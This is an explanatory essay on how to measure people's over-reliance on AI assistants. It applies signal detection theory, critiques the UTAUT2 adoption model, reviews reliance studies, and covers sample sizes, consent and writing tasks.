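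Trust is calibrated when a user's belief about an assistant matches its reliability, but UTAUT2 measures only the belief. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (2025) explains that in the original theory, usefulness, ease of use and social influence all have positive effects on intention. A higher rating on any of these therefore always raises predicted use, whether or not the assistant deserves it. If Peter gives the top rating to an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time, and later gives the same rating to one that is right 60 percent of the time, his predicted use doesn't change.

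This is a point of logic, and it doesn't show whether use and over-reliance are correlated in practice. Heavy users might accept a larger or smaller share of wrong answers than light users, and researchers have to measure both use and over-reliance to find out.

### Willingness to accept and ability to tell

Suppose two groups each receive 400 answers from the same assistant, 360 right and 40 wrong. (The numbers are invented.) Their use is identical.

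| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 360) | 340 | 350 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 10 | 30 |
| Under-reliance rate | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Over-reliance rate | 25% | 75% |
| Good decisions (right accepted or wrong rejected) | 92.5% | 90% |

Group B accepts three times as many wrong answers, but its share of good decisions is only 2.5 points lower, because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often conflate reliance with decision quality. A team that tracked only the share of good decisions here would hardly notice the difference between the groups.

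Group B might accept more wrong answers because it accepts nearly everything, or because it is worse at spotting errors. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each answer seems more or less sound to a person. Right answers seem sounder on average, but some wrong answers are convincing and some right ones look odd. The person accepts every answer that seems sounder than a certain threshold.

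The ability to tell right from wrong, called d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong one, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative criterion means that the person tends to accept. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the formulas:

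d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 75 percent becomes 0.674 and 25 percent becomes −0.674. For the two groups:

Group A: d′ = 1.593 + 0.674 = 2.27, and c = −½ × (1.593 − 0.674) = −0.46

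Group B: d′ = 1.915 − 0.674 = 1.24, and c = −½ × (1.915 + 0.674) = −1.29

Group B is more willing to accept answers and worse at telling which are right. If group A kept its ability but became as willing as group B, its over-reliance rate would rise from 25 to 56 percent. The difference in ability accounts for the rest of the gap between the groups' rates.

The distinction matters when a team chooses a remedy. If a warning made group B as wary as group A but no better at spotting errors, group B would accept about 13 fewer wrong answers and reject about 40 more right ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can fail to reveal such a shift.

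Being willing to accept isn't a fault in itself. The criterion that does least harm depends on the costs:

Best criterion = ln(cost ratio × wrong answers ÷ right answers) ÷ d′

The cost ratio is the harm from accepting a wrong answer divided by the harm from rejecting a right one. If the two harms are equal, as they might be for recipes, the best criterion for group A is about −0.97, so group A should accept answers more readily than it does. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as harmful, the best criterion is 0, and both groups accept answers too readily. The ratio is probably higher still for pills. So Joan is right to use different standards for recipes and medicines.

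In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who received rewards and feedback rejected more wrong answers. This seems to be mainly because they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Based on average acceptance rates, their d′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the other group, while their criterion was only slightly higher, at about −0.8 compared with −1.0.

### Measures that start from a person's own answer

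The worked example counts every answer, including those that merely confirm what someone already thought. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave those out by comparing people's answers before and after they see the advice, and calculate two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person started wrong and the advice was right

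Relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person started right and the advice was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, with an AI whose suggestions were wrong half the time. When the AI gave no explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6 percent and relative self-reliance was 71.9 percent. Someone with perfect judgment would score 100 percent on both.

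The second figure means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They mostly kept their first answer, whatever the AI suggested. Schemmer and colleagues took the figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two ratios are informative only when read together.

Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance in ten datasets with 1,229 people, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they followed correct advice 34 percent of the time and wrong advice 20 percent of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and too inclined to reject both. The results may differ from those for Shaw and Nave's puzzles partly because people are slow to give up an answer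 they have already committed to. The figures also cover only disagreements, so they aren't comparable with rates that count every answer.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI answer independently and a second person breaks any tie. In their simulations, this was about 4.5 points more accurate than ordinary advice. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tie-breaker sided against the AI only 47 percent of the time, whereas people receiving advice rejected it 80 percent of the time. The method still did better overall because the AI was usually right, and in those cases tie-breakers backed it far more often than people receiving advice did. A team that measured only over-reliance would therefore have chosen ordinary advice, the less accurate method.

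### A hypothesis about adoption beliefs

The beliefs in an adoption model plausibly affect the criterion more than they affect d′. Someone who finds an assistant useful, pleasant and trustworthy has a reason to accept any answer it gives. Telling a right answer from a wrong one depends more on knowing the subject and having a way to check.

Schemmer and colleagues' experiment gives the hypothesis some support. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to take its right advice and less likely to resist its wrong advice, and the two effects were about the same size. But people rated their trust after the task, so following the advice may have raised their trust rather than the reverse. Singh and colleagues' older experiment counts against the hypothesis. In their monitoring task, people who generally trusted automation more detected more of its failures, which suggests they were better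 at telling when it was working and when it wasn't.

A proper test would measure UTAUT2's predictors first, then give people a mix of right and wrong answers. Under the hypothesis, people with higher scores will accept more of both. The hypothesis would be wrong if higher scores were associated with a larger change in d′ (how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) than in c (how readily they accept answers overall), for example if people who rated an assistant as more useful accepted more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones.

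Researchers would have to compare z-scores rather than percentages. If group A's criterion fell by 0.3 and its ability stayed the same, it would accept 97 percent of right answers instead of 94, and 35 percent of wrong answers instead of 25. The percentage rises much more for wrong answers only because the group was already accepting nearly all the right ones.

Interventions can produce this pattern too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow advice more, and the effect didn't differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

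### The best defence of the model

Someone who asks an AI assistant twice as many questions will receive about twice as many wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they used three language models to classify 1,339 reported AI incidents. Incidents involving over-reliance increased as AI spread and made up a sustained share of the total. Press attention also affects how many incidents people report, but wider use very likely leads to more errors.

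That is a good reason to keep predicting use, particularly for a company that needs to know how many people a fault could reach. But use is only one of the three numbers being multiplied. In the worked example, group B would have to ask a third as many questions as group A to accept the same number of errors.

Defenders of the model could add that habit may predict less checking. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults named habitual use as a contributor to dependence on AI, and many described turning to a chatbot first, which makes the idea plausible. But people who turn to a chatbot first needn't believe whatever it tells them. One participant felt "slightly distressed" when there was no chatbot to double-check with, so checking was part of that person's habit, though not necessarily against anything more reliable. UTAUT2 links habit only to intention and use, so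 a finding that habit reduces checking would add a new link to the model.

Researchers can also add predictors, and questionnaires about beliefs do sometimes predict what people do with advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on scales of trust and intention correlated at 0.425 with following an AI's advice, and explained 18 percent of the variance. People with lower scores also made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

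But someone can follow more advice by accepting more right answers, more wrong ones or both, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these. Adding trust to UTAUT2 improves the list of predictors, but the outcome is still use. Researchers would learn more by keeping the seven predictors and measuring d′ and the criterion as outcomes instead of use. They could then test whether any of the beliefs predicts over-reliance.

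### What a team running an assistant should measure

A team can easily count messages and collect satisfaction ratings, but neither measures whether people accept errors. To measure that, the team must know which answers are right and which are wrong. It can plant errors in test sessions, or it can have experts grade a sample of answers from real conversations and then find out what the users did with them. Either way, it should include right answers, because otherwise a user who rejects everything would look ideal.

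Acceptance is harder to observe in a chat because, as *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out, people rephrase their questions and combine parts of several replies. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* looks for patterns in interaction logs, such as copying and pasting. But logs don't record what users do outside the chat, such as Joan's call to the pharmacist. The team could ask a sample of users a day or two later what they did and whether they checked with anyone.

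Studies should measure verification separately, partly because every answer shows whether someone checks, while a good assistant may make too few errors in a month to give a reliable over-reliance rate. How often people check can also change with the technology. *The Decision to Verify* cites research in which people answering medical questions fact-checked significantly less when they had access to AI.

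The team should report all of these measures by user group, since an average can hide a serious problem in one group. Suppose 900 younger users have an over-reliance rate of 15 percent and 100 older users have a rate of 65 percent. The overall rate is 20 percent, which describes neither group. Published research is no substitute for this breakdown, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices. Health, experience with the assistant and having someone to ask may matter more than age.

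### How many wrong answers are enough?

Suppose the team wants to know whether one group's over-reliance rate is 30 percent and another's is 20 percent. By the usual standards, it should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and only a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. These correspond to z-scores of 0.84 and 1.96. The number of wrong answers needed in each group is:

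(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² = 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01 = 290

To tell 25 percent from 20 percent, the team would need about 1,090 per group.

These have to be independent trials, such as 290 people who each see one wrong answer. Ten wrong answers shown to Peter provide much less information than ten shown to different people, because someone who accepted the first nine will probably accept the tenth. If each person sees *m* wrong answers, and the correlation between any two of a person's responses is *r*, the team must multiply 290 by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With ten wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 812 trials, or 82 people. Pitts and colleagues' experiment had 50 students and six errors each, for a total of 300 trials, which would barely be enough for one group even if they were independent.

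An audit requires far more answers because most of the ones sampled will be right. To find 290 errors per group, experts must mark about 5,800 answers if 5 percent are wrong, or 29,000 if 1 percent are wrong. The team can reduce this number by sampling more heavily from subjects where the assistant often fails, but the resulting rate will then apply to those subjects rather than to ordinary use.

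In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India followed 84.7 percent of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7 percent of its incorrect ones. With a version presented as coming from the health department, the figures were 90.5 and 9.1 percent. This large apparent improvement in telling right from wrong may be due to a small sample. One acceptance in 11 would give 9.1 percent, and if the figure comes from so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 40 percent.

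### Consent and harm

Planting errors involves some deception, and an error about medicines could cause the harm the team wants to prevent. A team therefore shouldn't plant errors in a live service, where it can't know who will act on them. It can instead invite people to a test session and ask them what a fictional patient should do about his pills.

Participants should know in advance that some answers may be wrong. This will probably make them more careful, so the team may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use. To check, the team can tell half of them that the assistant can make mistakes, a warning many chatbots already give, and the other half that researchers have deliberately inserted mistakes. If both halves accept the same share of wrong answers, the fuller warning does not change the result, and everyone should get it.

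Before each participant leaves, the team should go through every planted error and ask them to explain the correct answer in their own words. Even then, someone who reads that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy, as some of Liao and Sundar's participants did, might remember the claim and forget the correction. The risk is greater for people with memory problems, who may also be unable to give informed consent. It would be safer to plant no errors for them and to observe their ordinary use of the assistant instead, with their agreement and a relative present.

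Audits don't add any errors, but they require permission to read conversations that may be very private. If an auditor discovers that the assistant has told Peter to take two pills that are dangerous together, the team also has to warn him at once, even though it then can't find out whether he would have checked the advice.

### Writing and other open-ended tasks

If Peter asks for help with a letter appealing a pension decision, the assistant may produce a draft with a good opening, a clumsy second paragraph and a wrong date. He might keep the opening, rewrite the rest and ask for another version. There is no single answer to accept, and most of the letter is neither right nor wrong. Personal advice raises the same difficulty, since a personal or moral question may have no objectively correct answer (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026).

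One solution is to measure how much of the assistant's text a person keeps. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* proposes scores for the similarity between an AI's suggestions and the person's final text. These scores show influence, but not necessarily over-reliance, since Peter may keep a sentence because it is good. Ibrahim and colleagues instead suggest counting it as over-reliance when someone relies on the assistant and doesn't achieve their goal. This works better when success depends mainly on the advice. If Peter relies on the assistant to write an excellent letter and loses his appeal because the rules are against him, this measure would wrongly count that as over-reliance.

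Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, ask people how they use the assistant. They developed a questionnaire of 20 items and tested it on 382 undergraduates at an American university. It distinguishes four types of reliance:

| Type | What it means | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Planning how to use AI and evaluating what it produces | "I verify facts in text produced by generative AI tools against authoritative sources." |
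| Instrumental | Handing over limited tasks | "I use generative AI tools to rephrase or clarify complex sentences in my drafts." |
| Dependent | Handing over most of the work and accepting the result | "I rarely question the accuracy or reliability of suggestions" from AI tools. |
| Dialogic | Developing ideas through conversation | "I use generative AI tools as brainstorming partners to explore new ideas or perspectives." |

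The scale improves on asking how often students use ChatGPT, because two daily users can get very different scores. Hossain and Nawmi split strategic reliance into planning and critical evaluation because students reported much more evaluating than planning.

Critical evaluation and dependent reliance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.09. One would expect a stronger negative correlation, because students who verify facts should disagree that they rarely question accuracy. Hossain and Nawmi treat the result as evidence that the two are distinct, but it may partly reflect how much students use AI. A student who hardly uses it has little reason to agree with either statement, while a heavy user has more opportunity to do both. This would push the correlation upwards and could hide a real negative relationship between checking and dependence. Comparing students who use AI equally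 often would help to test this.

The scale also relies on people to report their own lapses. Seven of the 14 students interviewed described handing over most of their work, but always as something they used to do. They may have changed, or been reluctant to admit that they still did it. Hossain and Nawmi recommend comparing the scores with interaction logs and advise against using the scale to detect misconduct.

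A team can still score the parts of a piece of writing that are either right or wrong. In a test session, it could put a false date or an invented reference into a draft and see whether the error is still in the final version. This would show whether Peter had checked the date, but not whether he had let the assistant do too much of his thinking.
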